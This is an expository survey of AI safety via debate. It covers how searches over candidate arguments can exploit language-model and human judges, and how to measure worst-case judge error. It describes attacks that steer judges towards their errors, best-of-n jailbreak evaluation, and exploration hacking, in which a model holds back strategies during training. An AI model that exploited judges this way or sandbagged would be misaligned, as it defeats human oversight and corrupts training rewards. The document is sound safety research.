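# Language-model judges as test subjects for optimized attacks on debate judging

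## Debate, its judges and the problem of misleading arguments

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions the supervisor could not answer alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the developer trains the systems on the verdicts. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* because, under ordinary supervision, a person can rate an answer only as far as that person can check it, and a capable system may produce answers with flaws too subtle for any reviewer to notice. This problem is usually called scalable oversight. Debate tries to address it by rewarding a second, equally capable system for finding the flaws.

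The judge may be the weak point in debate. If some arguments win whether or not they are true, a debater trained to win will increasingly use them. Identifying these arguments takes experiments, many of which use a language model as the judge because people read slowly and must be paid.

### A story that the judge has not read

Suppose a science-fiction story of several thousand words ends with a pilot turning her ship around, and two debaters argue about why she did it. The first says she saw survivors on the moon below, and the second says her fuel was running out. Both debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only the question, the two answers and what the debaters write. The first debater quotes a line about a light on the surface. The second replies that the light was a reflection. The first then quotes the next line, in which the light blinks in a pattern, and the judge decides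 for the first debater after reading a few dozen words of debate.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports debates of this kind with people in all three roles. The questions came from the harder part of QuALITY, a reading test built on long texts, where most readers with 45 seconds per story answered incorrectly and readers with unlimited time answered correctly. On each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so the judge could trust them. One round could therefore show the judge at most about 1.8% of an average story. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue the debate.

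The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. After two extra rounds, a judge who put 80% on the right answer scored about −0.42, and one who put 80% on the wrong answer scored about −2.42. A debater's score was log₂ of the probability the judge gave to that debater's side, whether or not that side was correct.

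This setup depends heavily on genuine quotations. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar study with language models as the debaters. They point out that without genuine quotations, the debater on the wrong side could make up another story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to notice.

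To test whether the second debater helps, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single adviser. The adviser argues for the correct answer half the time and the incorrect one otherwise, and the judge does not know which. Michael and colleagues measured 84% judge accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy, but the difference disappeared when GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, replaced the human debaters. Khan and colleagues used more persuasive model debaters and did find a difference. People judged correctly 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, while model judges did so 76% and 54% of the time. With no adviser at all, people were correct 60% of the time and models 48%, which is about the rate expected from guessing between two answers.

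Some of the gap may come from how consultancy works. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) objects that an adviser who must defend an answer it would not endorse makes an artificially weak comparison, and prefers "open consultancy", where the adviser is not forced to take a side. Michael and colleagues chose the forced version as a worst case of what a single unreliable adviser might do. The objection is a strong one if the aim is to measure how good debate is overall, but forced consultancy is more informative about how far one advocate can lead a judge astray.

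In another form of debate, only one system proposes a solution. The other criticizes it, and the judge decides whether to accept the solution.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every word (or fragment of a word) that could come next. It writes by drawing one word at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. A sampled answer is the result of one such run, and a second run on the same question may give a different answer. A model judge may therefore give different verdicts on the same debate, and an experimenter can estimate how often it favours each side by asking several times. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, sampled their model judge eight times on every exchange and averaged the votes. If six of the eight favoured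 the system that had proposed a solution, that system received 0.75 and its critic 0.25.

These numbers serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A model repeatedly produces many outputs, each output receives a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. The procedure has access only to the rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most familiar version, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, note that such preferences can reflect length or persuasiveness as well as correctness. Michael and colleagues warn that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training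 produces models that merely sound truthful.

Debate keeps this setup but changes what the judge sees before scoring. It is primarily a training method. Irving and colleagues point out that once training is over, the system can state its answer without a debate.

### Lying, refuting and the judge without errors

The method depends on the claim that, in a debate, lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the pilot's story, a false account of her motives has to fit every line the opponent might quote, while the opponent needs to find only one that does not fit. If this holds in general, the best way to beat an able opponent is to tell the truth, so training debaters to win also trains them to be honest.

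Irving and colleagues support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. Put in the judge's place an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With one adviser, who offers a statement x about the question q, the arrangement answers yes when

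∃x H(q, x) = 1,

that is, when some statement satisfies the judge. Add an opponent who replies with y, and the condition becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

Now the first debater needs a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another layer to this requirement. With polynomially many turns and perfect play, the game can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which contains the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. On the field's usual assumptions, the judge alone could settle only a much smaller class of questions.

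One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are up to a billion and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, Bob again picks a half with a wrong count, and after about thirty steps they reach a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

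The judge in this theory, they write, is "limited but free of error", and the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime game, one mistake in a billion by the judge is enough for the false answer to win, even when both sides play perfectly. If the judge takes a single composite number for a prime, Alice can add one to the true total and, at every split, place the surplus in the half that contains this number. Bob has to follow her there, since she has said nothing false anywhere else, and at the last step the judge rules for Alice.

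Irving and colleagues did not assume that people resemble H. One of their worries was belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. They suggested majority votes, training and better selection of judges as possible remedies, and left it to experiment whether people judge well enough. They also wrote that debate does not address robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen or altered to make a trained system get them wrong. That remark was about the safety of AI systems in general, not the judge in particular. But an argument chosen because a judge misreads it is much like an adversarial example, and nothing in the PSPACE result protects against it.

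Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, described debate as an amplifier. It leads to better answers than unaided thought when the judge can follow reasoning and gives up a bias once somebody exposes it, but to worse answers when the judge welcomes whatever confirms the bias, because the debaters learn to supply it. Their intuition was that debate works above some threshold of ability and fails below it, but they did not know on which side people fall. Liu and colleagues found that rhetorical tricks planted in debates about detective stories can sway people.

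### Ordinary debates and chosen ones

A judge would decide 900 of 1,000 possible debates correctly. If debates are drawn at random, the judge errs 10% of the time, which is the average-case error. If an attacker has found out by trial which 100 debates the judge gets wrong and chooses only from those, the same judge errs every time, so the worst-case error is 100%.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, states the point formally. Assume that a human judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions x drawn from some distribution μ:

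Pr over x ∼ μ of (the judge is wrong on x) ≤ ε.

The difficulty is that μ could stand for the questions people normally meet or for the questions that reach them once trained debaters control the conversation. The second set may consist almost entirely of the small fraction of normal questions that people get wrong, in which case a low error rate on normal questions offers no protection. Irving sketches a partial repair, in which the critic may overrule the judge on up to a fraction ε of questions, so that a claim wins only if its support survives that many errors. In an exchange that left the matter open, one reader replied that the critic could use the whole allowance on the few judgments that matter to the question at hand, and so defeat true claims along with false ones.

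The 2018 paper included a small experiment in which some misleading arguments succeeded. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time, and its mistakes were scattered across the digits. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns revealing pixels, the honest side won on 88.9% of the images, even though an image counted as lost if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. But the successful lies were concentrated on two digits, since it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The rules were probably to blame. Debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the honest one could not show the blank space that rules out an 8, and the liar's search found this gap without anyone describing it.

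Training can exploit a judge's errors much as a deliberate attacker would. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect a judge's random errors to average out over many rounds of training and worry only about systematic ones. Random lapses in attention favor no particular style of argument, but if a judge reliably overrates technical vocabulary, debaters get slightly more reward whenever they use it and learn to use it more. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the likely sources of systematic error in people. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) extends the point to research done by AI, where optimization leaves behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

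The 84% that Michael and colleagues measured is therefore closer to an average-case figure. Their debaters were skilled and tried to win, but they wrote each speech by hand, and nobody searched thousands of candidate speeches for ones that fooled the judge. Irving and Askell had warned that in an experiment with unpractised debaters, honesty might win only because nobody had yet learned to lie well.

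Estimating the worst case requires a search in which a judge answers again and again. Khan and colleagues used over a thousand hours of annotators' time without attempting such a search against people. A model judge can answer that often, but it may make different mistakes from a person. Buhl and colleagues, whose training plan also relies on a simulated human judge, therefore need two separate claims, one that people's systematic errors about the truth are bounded and another that the simulation's systematic errors about people are bounded. Good average accuracy does not establish the second claim. Two judges who each get 900 of the same 1,000 debates right may share all of their 100 mistakes or none of them. An attacker who has studied one judge knows every weakness of the other if they share all their mistakes, but learns nothing useful about the other if they share none. This leaves open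 whether a model can stand in for a person when the aim is to find arguments that mislead people.

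## What a cheap judge makes measurable

With a model judge, an experimenter can measure how the judge's error rate grows as an attacker tries harder. The same measurement with human judges would take more judgments than any debate study has collected.

### Measuring a judge under attack

For this purpose, a judge is a function that takes a question q and a transcript t and returns a number:

J(q, t) = the probability that the judge chooses side A.

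A single verdict for side A could come from a J of 0.55 or 0.99, so estimating J takes repeated verdicts. Irving similarly treats a person as a function from questions to probability distributions over answers, because human answers vary too.

Let w(q, t) be the probability that the judge chooses the wrong side. Its average over ordinary debates is the average-case error. Now suppose an attacker who argues for the wrong answer writes n candidate arguments and submits the one that a judge used for the search rates highest. If tₙ is the resulting transcript, the judge error at attack budget n is

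E(n) = the average of w(q, tₙ) over the questions q.

E(1) is the judge's error rate when the attacker writes only one argument and submits it. A judge whose error rate rises from 10% at n = 1 to 12% at n = 1,000 is much safer to train against than one whose error rate rises from 5% to 60%, although the second judge has a lower error rate in an ordinary test.

E(n) includes mistakes the judge would have made anyway. The attack success rate excludes them by counting only the share of initially correct verdicts that the attack turns into wrong ones. If a judge decides 80 of 100 ordinary debates correctly and the attack reverses 20 of those 80, the error rises from 20% to 40% and the attack success rate is 25%. Some researchers use the same name for the share of all verdicts that are wrong, so two published rates may not be comparable.

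A third measure ignores correctness. Liu and colleagues, who planted rhetorical tricks on one side of each debate, wanted to know how far a trick moves people towards the side that uses it. They set X to +1 when side A used the trick, −1 when side B did and 0 when neither did, and fitted

logit P(judge chooses A) = α + βX.

The shift towards the manipulated side is then

Δ = ½ [σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)],

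where σ turns log-odds back into a probability. In other words, Δ is half the difference between side A's chance of winning when A uses the trick and its chance when B does. If those chances are 62% and 44%, the shift is 9 percentage points.

The shift can be large while accuracy stays the same. If a trick helps the true side as much as the false one, and each side uses it equally often in an experiment, the gains and losses in accuracy cancel. Training would still reward the trick, and the verdicts would then depend less on which side is right.

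Measuring E(n) and the attack success rate requires known correct answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that formal analyses of debate often avoid this requirement by treating human judgments as correct by definition. Under that definition a human judge cannot err, so there is no judge error to measure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead assumes that every output has a true quality that somebody could in theory discover. Experiments on judge error need this assumption, and in practice they also need questions with established answers, such as mysteries with a published solution.

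### What a model judge allows and a person does not

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, analyzed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by model judges. Each person judged only one debate, because reading one debate can affect how a person judges the next. A model judge has no memory of earlier debates unless the experimenter supplies it. Liu and colleagues gave their six model judges a fresh context for every debate, so the same judge could read a debate both with and without the trick. With people, they had to compare different groups of readers.

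The 75,000 decisions, however, came from eight models, some of them instructed to hold a particular belief. Decisions from 507 people show how much judges differ from one another, while repeated calls to one model give only a precise estimate of how that model behaves.

Repeated verdicts are also a slow way to estimate J. When J is near 0.5, eight verdicts give an estimate with a standard error of about 18 percentage points, and reducing this to 2 points takes 625 verdicts. Some models let the experimenter read the probability directly. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), the judge model's probabilities for "1" and "2" decide which debater wins. Direct access to the probability helps a search a lot, because it can detect that a new candidate has raised the wrong side's chance from 30% to 33% even though the verdict has not changed. The advantage shrinks if the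 judge writes out its reasoning first, because the final probability then depends on the reasoning produced in that run, and the experimenter has to average over several runs again.

A model judge also allows much closer control over what changes between two trials. Carro and colleagues compared panels of model judges that were identical, including in speaking order, except for the belief assigned to one member. To do the same with people, an experimenter would have to replace one juror with another, who would differ in many other ways. Kenton and colleagues kept their judge frozen throughout training, so any change in the verdicts had to come from the debaters.

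Exact reruns are hard to get. Carro and colleagues ran the commercial models at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness by making a model always choose the most probable next word. But Liu and colleagues warn that nobody can regenerate a language model's outputs exactly, so they published all 68 of their debates. A company can also change or withdraw a model it hosts. Running a stored copy of an open model with the same software on the same hardware comes closest to an exact rerun.

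Another advantage of open models is access to their weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Carro and colleagues used this access to alter the internal activity of three small open models, giving them true or false beliefs before the debate. An experimenter with the weights can also calculate which parts of a transcript push the verdict in which direction, rather than finding out by trial and error. Experimenters have no similar access to human judges or to most commercial models.

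### The cost of a search

Liu and colleagues paid each participant $4.50 for about 15 minutes of work, during which the participant judged one debate, and added $0.50 for a correct verdict. Suppose an experimenter wants to search 64 candidate arguments in each of 100 debates, with eight judgments per candidate. The number of judgments is

100 × 64 × 8 = 51,200,

which at $4.50 each comes to $230,400 before any bonuses. The judges would work for 12,800 hours, and if each of them may judge only once, the experimenter has to recruit 51,200 people. Liu and colleagues released their study in stages and collected 400 submissions in 14 days. At that pace the search would take almost five years.

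Model providers charge by the token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Judging from the minimum reading times that Liu and colleagues set, their transcripts were roughly 610 to 830 words long. With 800 words of debate plus the question and instructions, a model judge would read about 1,200 tokens per judgment, or 61 million for the whole search. Prices vary widely between models and change often, but the search would cost about $61 at $1 per million tokens and about $610 at $10. Having the judge write 400 tokens of reasoning before each verdict would add about $100, assuming a price of $5 per million tokens written.

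Model judges are cheaper than people at any price below about $3,750 per million tokens, so the choice of model hardly affects the comparison. An experimenter could save money by dropping poor candidates after one or two human judgments, but even with a tenfold saving, human judging would still cost $23,000. At $1 per million tokens, the original $230,400 would pay for 192 million model judgments, enough to try 240,000 candidates in each debate instead of 64.

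### What a search proves

A search for persuasive arguments can appear to succeed when it has found nothing. Suppose all 64 candidates are equally persuasive and each wins half the time. After eight judgments of each, there is about a 90% chance that at least one candidate has won seven or eight times. The experimenter therefore has to collect new judgments on the selected argument and report only those.

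If the argument still wins, the search has shown that this judge decides for the wrong side on this question when it reads this transcript. That one case proves the judge has a weakness, but it doesn't show how common such cases are or whether another judge shares the weakness.

The fault may also lie partly with the opponent. When Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches to include a trick, they left the other side's unchanged, so nobody in the debate could point the trick out. This is a sensible way to isolate the trick's effect on the reader. But a search for arguments that could win in training should let the opponent answer each candidate, because an argument that beats only a fixed reply may fail against a debater who can respond to it.

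A failed search supports a narrower conclusion. Suppose an attacker writes n candidates independently, each with the same probability p of defeating the judge. The probability that none succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After n failures, 3/n is therefore an approximate upper limit on p at 95% confidence. For 64 failures the limit is about 4.7%.

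Even within that limit, an attacker that tries more candidates could defeat the judge almost every time. If one candidate in 1,000 succeeds, a search of 64 will find nothing 94% of the time, while a search of 10,000 will almost certainly find at least one success. The limit also applies only to candidates written in the same way, because an attacker that learns from its failures, or a more capable model, has a different p.

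A search with 64 candidates on each of 100 questions involves 6,400 candidates, but these are not 6,400 independent tries, because 64 failures on an easy question are weak evidence about a hard one. If the search fails on all 100 questions, it is safer to conclude that it would succeed on at most about 3% of questions drawn from the same source.

The attacker may also not have tried very hard. Carro and colleagues required their model debaters to keep to an assigned line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position. Buhl and colleagues worry about a more deliberate version called exploration hacking, in which a model avoids strategies that would earn high rewards so that training does not reinforce them. They propose, among other checks, sampling many answers from a trusted model and keeping the best. That answer gives a lower bound on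 what a model should be able to find with more training, so a debater that falls short of it may be holding back. Here, a successful search is more useful than a failed one, because a stronger attacker should do at least as well as the search did and might succeed where it failed.

### Errors in unknown places

Theorists have their own reason to want such measurements. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a debate protocol with worst-case guarantees and proves that it is the best possible for each problem unless one assumes more about the structure of human judgments. Any stronger guarantee would therefore have to rest on some fact about the human judges.

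Irving assumes that people err on at most a fraction ε of questions from a distribution μ. He wants assumptions like this to be plausible in advance, testable by experiment and useful in proofs. This one covers only errors whose location is unknown, and he hopes other means can deal with the rest.

Searching for attacks on a model judge could help locate the errors. Each confirmed success identifies a type of question or argument that might also mislead people. If a test on people confirms that it does, the protocol's designers can try to remove that error.

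Such a search could also show how easily an attacker can steer a debate towards the errors. An attacker who draws n questions from μ and keeps one can raise the error rate to at most nε, so if ε is 1%, the assumption gives no protection once n reaches 100. Trained debaters may raise it further, because they can bring up questions that are very rare under μ. Irving points out that an experimenter can always read these questions off from the debaters' behaviour. With a model judge, anyone can train debaters and record the questions without employing people. But debaters trained against a model will steer towards that model's errors, which people may not share.

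A search against a model judge can't measure ε for people, or μ if it means the questions that people normally meet. One reader of Irving's proposal asked how an experiment could check ε when many of the important questions have no known answers. One suggestion in reply was to compare ordinary judgments with those of larger, more expert teams who take more time, which would give some idea of ε if μ is known. Another was to raise ε until the protocol stops making progress on useful tasks and then reduce it slightly. That would set ε to about the largest allowance for error that keeps the protocol useful, but people might still err more often than it permits. Buhl and colleagues propose using trial debates to estimate human error, but they also don't specify what level would be low enough.

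Estimating ε for people is fairly cheap when the answers are known. By the 3/n rule, 300 independent judgments without an error would put ε below about 1%, and at $4.50 each they would cost $1,350. If people make errors, the study needs more judgments to reach the same precision, but still far fewer than 51,200. The estimate would hold only for questions drawn from the same distribution μ. Once an attacker chooses the questions, the cost becomes prohibitive.

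## Selecting and searching for arguments that win

The simplest way to attack a judge is to write many arguments and submit the best one. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes the arguments and a judge scores them. This requires no training and no access to either model's internals.

### Best-of-n step by step

An attacker who must defend the wrong answer sends a model the same request for an argument n times. A search judge scores each argument in the context of the debate, for example by its probability of choosing the attacker's side. The attacker submits the highest-scoring argument. In a debate with several rounds, the attacker repeats this in each round.

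If each argument independently wins with probability p, the chance that at least one of the n would win is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each candidate argument has an independent 5% chance of winning (p = 0.05) and a writer generates 32 of them (n = 32), the chance of having at least one winning argument to submit is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. Raising that chance to 99% takes 90 candidates.

However, questions differ in difficulty, so the average p can mislead. If p is 0.10 on half the questions and zero on the other half, the average is still 0.05, but 32 candidates include a winner on only 48% of the questions, and no number of candidates can raise that above 50%. When an attack stops improving as n grows, the remaining questions may be ones for which this writer cannot produce a persuasive argument.

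The formula also gives only the chance that the candidates include a winning argument. The attacker still has to identify it, and a search judge whose preferences differ from those of the judge who decides the debate will sometimes reject it.

### How far selection moves the text

Best-of-n changes how often the attacker submits an argument, but it cannot produce anything the model would not have written anyway. Let P(x) be the probability that the model writes argument x on a single try. The attacker can submit x only if it turns up among the n candidates, so its probability after selection, Pₙ(x), is at most n times what it was:

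Pₙ(x) ≤ n P(x).

The usual measure of the overall change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(Pₙ(x)/P(x)) over the submitted arguments. Its unit is the nat. For best-of-n it satisfies

divergence ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n.

To see why, let u be the fraction of the model's possible arguments that score lower than x. For x to be selected, the other n − 1 candidates must all score lower, so selection multiplies the probability of x by n uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of this factor is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Since u for the winning candidate is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, the average of ln u is −1/n, and the formula follows. Ties between scores make the divergence smaller, so the formula is an upper bound.

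At n = 16 the bound is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats, and at n = 1,000 it is only 5.9. The bound adds up across rounds, so a debater who picks the best of 16 in each of three rounds can drift by up to 5.5 nats, about as far as one who picks once from 670 complete sets of speeches.

These distances are small. An argument that wins after best-of-16 selection is one the model would have produced fairly often without selection, so ordinary debates will probably expose the same weakness in the judge eventually. But best-of-n is unlikely to find a weakness that only very unusual text can trigger. Reinforcement learning against the judge can go much further because it changes the model that writes the arguments.

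### Why the winning score is too high

An attacker who picks the argument with the highest score from a search judge tends to pick one that the judge's errors favoured. Suppose 16 arguments for the wrong answer win 30% of the time on average, and their true chances of winning vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The attacker estimates each argument's chance from eight verdicts, which adds a random error of about 16 points. The highest score will then be around 63%, but the argument that received it will win only about 39% of the time, so more than two thirds of the apparent improvement is luck.

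With 200 verdicts per argument, the best score would be about 49% and the selected argument would win about 47% of the time. The extra verdicts make the score a more accurate estimate of the argument's win rate and help the attacker find a stronger argument.

New verdicts on the selected argument from the same judge correct for luck but not for the judge's biases. A judge that overrates arguments with many quotations will overrate them again when it evaluates the argument a second time. This doesn't matter if the claim is only that this particular judge can be misled, because the bias is then the weakness under study. If the claim is that the argument is persuasive more generally, it has to be tested on a held-out judge. Taking the probability directly from the model's output removes only the random variation between verdicts, so the bias remains.

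Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, measured this kind of inflation outside debate. They studied jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with a harmful request, and the automatic judges that decide whether an attempt has succeeded. They ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 harmful requests, and the best-of-n attack made up to 10,000 attempts per request. One automatic judge flagged the outputs that it rated as harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of the flagged outputs. They considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but its account of how the ratings were distributed agrees with the counts.)

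The best-of-n formula explains how this can happen if p is the judge's false-alarm rate. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000 will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless outputs. Jailbreak evaluations usually count an attack as successful once the judge flags any output, so a best-of-n attack can score close to 100% without obtaining anything harmful. Schwinn and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that were harmful. In one of their comparisons, the correction changed best-of-n from the most successful attack to the least. They also tracked several attacks during optimization and found no clear increase in how harmful people considered the outputs.

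They advise collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. With a precision of 22% and independent errors, ten flagged outputs would include at least one harmful one 91% of the time. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because a judge that misinterprets a request may do so every time. Someone also has to read the ten outputs to find any harmful ones.

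Agreement between a search judge and a held-out judge is weak evidence that both are right. Schwinn and colleagues gave four other safety judges a sample of the outputs, half harmful and half harmless, and the judges did little better than chance. This was partly because the sample contained only outputs the first judge had flagged, so obvious refusals were mostly missing. But the judges also made the same mistakes. On outputs that all the other judges had got wrong, the accuracy of three of the four fell from 51–59% to 17–30%.

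Debate experiments avoid part of this problem when they use questions with known answers. The experimenter can check the first judge's verdict against the known answer and use the held-out judge only to test how widely an argument persuades.

### When both debaters select

Selecting arguments can make verdicts worse, but judges became more accurate when Khan and colleagues gave both debaters best-of-n selection in 2024. Their models are now old, but the reason for the result still matters.

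GPT-4-Turbo scored each candidate argument without access to the story, just like the judge. Both debaters wrote at the same time, so in place of the opponent's argument it saw a placeholder in which the opponent merely claimed to be right. The score was the log probability that GPT-4-Turbo would choose the debater's answer. In an example from the paper, two arguments for the same answer received probabilities of 99.98% and about 95%. Almost any argument wins against a bare claim to be right, so these scores mostly measured how good an argument looked when nobody opposed it.

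To measure persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters, which were different models with different amounts of selection or revision. Each pair debated the same questions twice, swapping answers in between. The results gave every debater an Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. A debater with rating E₁ should beat one with rating E₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

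A rating lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection led Claude 2.1 without selection by 141 points, which corresponds to a 69% win rate. The ratings depend only on who won, so calculating them doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

Khan and colleagues then used the answers to calculate two further ratings for each debater, one for when it defended the correct answer (E_C) and one for when it defended the incorrect answer (E_I). When two copies of the same debater meet, the formula predicts that the judge will be right with probability

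1 / (1 + 10^((E_I − E_C)/400)).

Accuracy depends only on the gap between the two ratings. If selection adds 80 points to both, the debaters become more persuasive but accuracy stays the same. If the gap grows from 100 to 200 points, accuracy rises from 64% to 76%. In the tournament, the more persuasive debaters had larger gaps, and judges were more often correct when these debaters argued against copies of themselves.

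Genuine quotations probably account for much of this. In a separate test, judges did worse when the debaters could only make arguments and better when they could only quote. A story usually contains more lines that support the correct answer, so a debater on that side is more likely to find a decisive quotation by writing 16 drafts. The incorrect side could also benefit from selection, because its drafts varied more in the persuasiveness scores they received and best-of-n discarded the weak ones.

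The improvement carried over to new questions and to two other judges that had played no part in selecting the arguments. It was smaller when the scorer and the judge were different models. With GPT-4-Base as the scorer and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy was lower and depended less on the debaters' skill. A closer match between scorer and judge therefore made judging more accurate, which is the opposite of what an attacker would expect. This would make sense if matching them helps both debaters but helps the one with better evidence more.

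Increasing the number of candidates beyond 16 did not make GPT-4-Turbo more persuasive. However, Khan and colleagues also raised the randomness of the writing when they went to 32, so we cannot tell whether larger searches would have kept improving persuasiveness at the original setting.

### When only one side selects

In an attack on a judge, the attacker searches through n arguments for the wrong answer, while the opponent may not search at all. Under the Elo formula, this can lower the judge's accuracy even when selection by both sides would raise it. Suppose that without selection, a debater is rated 100 points higher on the correct side than on the incorrect side, so the judge is right 64% of the time. Suppose also that selection adds 100 points to the correct side and 60 to the incorrect side. If both debaters select, the gap grows to 140 points and accuracy rises to 69%. If only the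 attacker does, the gap shrinks to 40 points and accuracy drops to 56%.

Khan and colleagues did find that judges became less accurate under consultancy, where the adviser has no opponent, as the adviser chose from more drafts. Accuracy fell because advisers defending the wrong answer gained more from selection. They suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones, which left more room to improve at defending incorrect ones.

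Some of the decline follows from arithmetic. Let c be the share of honest advisers whom the judge believes and i the share of dishonest ones. If half the advisers are honest, the judge's accuracy is

½ + ½(c − i).

If an adviser is so persuasive that the judge always believes it, both shares equal 1 and accuracy drops to 50%. In general, if the judge believes advisers a fraction w of the time and w is above one half, accuracy cannot exceed 1.5 − w. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the model judge in this comparison believed the adviser about 90% of the time, so its accuracy could not exceed about 60%, whatever the advisers wrote. Debate has no equivalent limit, because believing one debater means rejecting the other.

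Accuracy under consultancy was therefore low partly because the judge was very trusting. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael, Samuel Arnesen and David Rein later repeated the comparison with a judge they had trained to give well-calibrated probabilities. According to Michael's talk, debate was still the only method for which more skilled advocates led to significantly better verdicts.

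### A tree of solutions, critiques and rebuttals

The placeholder reply was the weakest part of the 2024 search because no candidate faced a real opponent. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) replaces it with a tree of possible debates. A proposer model writes 50 solutions to a problem. A critic writes 50 critiques of each solution, and the proposer writes 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, the judge, then reads every complete exchange and estimates the probability that the solution is correct.

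The tree can show the effect of many different attack budgets without any new writing. If the candidates in a pool of N are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), and a debater draws n of them with replacement and keeps the best, the candidate with rank r is chosen with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that every draw ranks at or below r, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below r. In a pool of 50, the chance of choosing the top candidate rises from 2% at n = 1 to 18% at n = 10.

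In the version without rebuttals, a solution's score is the average verdict it receives when the critic chooses the most damaging of m critiques. The proposer then chooses the highest-scoring of n solutions. The researchers can therefore increase either m or n while holding the other constant. They measured how often the chosen solution was correct, which is what a developer would want training to improve. This can differ from the judge's accuracy, because a judge that makes many errors may still give correct solutions higher scores on average.

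In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the debates and Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller open model, judged them. The 28 problems came from programming, formal mathematical proof and the ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles, and Sonnet usually failed to solve most of them. For each problem, Sonnet wrote about 52,500 pieces of text, which cost about $500. The judging cost only about $3 per problem, so with a cheap judge, nearly all the expense of a search is in writing the candidates.

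With no critic, selection raised the share of correct solutions on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, it led the judge to accept more solutions while fewer of them were correct, which means selection was exploiting the judge's mistakes. Adding a critic largely removed this effect. The proposer won less often, but the chosen solutions were more accurate.

Rebuttals helped further on programming and the puzzles but hurt on the proofs. To check whether debate helped only because it involved more text, Arcadia Alignment let the proposer do a comparable amount of extra reasoning before answering. Debate still did better on programming and the puzzles, but the extra reasoning helped more on the proofs. The results were similar when the judge could reason before deciding and when the researchers chose 30 problems at random.

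By contrast, a critic that chose the most damaging of ten critiques did only about as well as one that wrote a single critique. A follow-up analysis suggests that additional critiques help mainly through averaging. Scoring a solution by its average verdict over many critiques gave a large improvement, but choosing the harshest critique usually added little. This fits the earlier point about noisy scores, since a solution may survive a single critique because that critique was poor, and averaging over many removes some of that luck.

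The effect of a stronger critic also varied between problems. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, where the best critiques included a specific input that would make the program fail. On another problem, even the best critiques included no such input, and selecting among them made the result worse.

One successful critique attacked a program that uses an incorrect formula for a problem about a random walk on a tree. The solution had a 59% chance of acceptance after a weak critique and zero after this stronger one. The stronger critique considers a centre point with two branches of length one and claims that visiting both ends takes four steps on average, whereas the formula gives six. The correct answer is five, because it takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other. The critique was right that the formula fails on this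 input, but it convinced the judge with a wrong number. A similar miscalculation could presumably have defeated a correct program.

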